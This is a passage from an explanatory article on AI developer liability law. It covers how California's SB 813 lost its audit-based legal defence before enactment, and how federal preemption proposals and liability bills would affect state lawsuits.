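In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the defence. Certification would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The June 2026 version of the bill no longer included this presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists that version's provisions, and none of them protects a developer from suit.

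Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no legal defence and no presumption of due care. In a suit over harm from AI, the performance of an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause doesn't specify how much weight a court should give to a good result. A developer's failure to follow a standard under the law isn't enough on its own to establish liability.

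The law also does not require developers to have an audit. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for independent verification organizations, which assess AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

California has therefore kept the incentive that liability provides but given up the main inducement for developers to volunteer for audits. Developers may still want an audit to reassure customers or to help them in court, but those reasons probably won't attract the developers with the most to hide.

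### Federal law and state lawsuits

Congress could still weaken liability by overriding state law. Most current proposals target state regulation, and their effect on lawsuits is less clear.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the FRONTIER Act's bar on new state obligations matches the functions the bill would regulate. According to PRIA's unofficial summary, states could still enforce general laws that do not target developers. Ordinary negligence law seems to be one of these. A new state law imposing strict liability only on frontier developers might be blocked unless Congress adopts Trahan's plan to let stronger state laws survive.

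A separate House proposal would override state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the proposal would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, along with general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. A negligence suit can depend on how a developer trained its model, so courts might have to decide whether the proposal applied to such suits.

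Senate negotiators want to impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but liability is not among the areas listed.

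Other draft bills would make it easier to sue. Senator Marsha Blackburn's would create federal claims against developers for negligence and under strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the bill would pre-empt some state rules but let states pass more protective laws. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed another draft with the same general aim.

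A federal minimum that still allowed state lawsuits would resemble the joint use of regulation and liability in Shavell's model. Congress could set the minimum lower than it would without liability, because courts would still make some developers do more. If a federal law displaced those lawsuits, developers would have the protection that California's legislature took out of SB 813, and the federal duties would have to be as strict as if liability did not exist.
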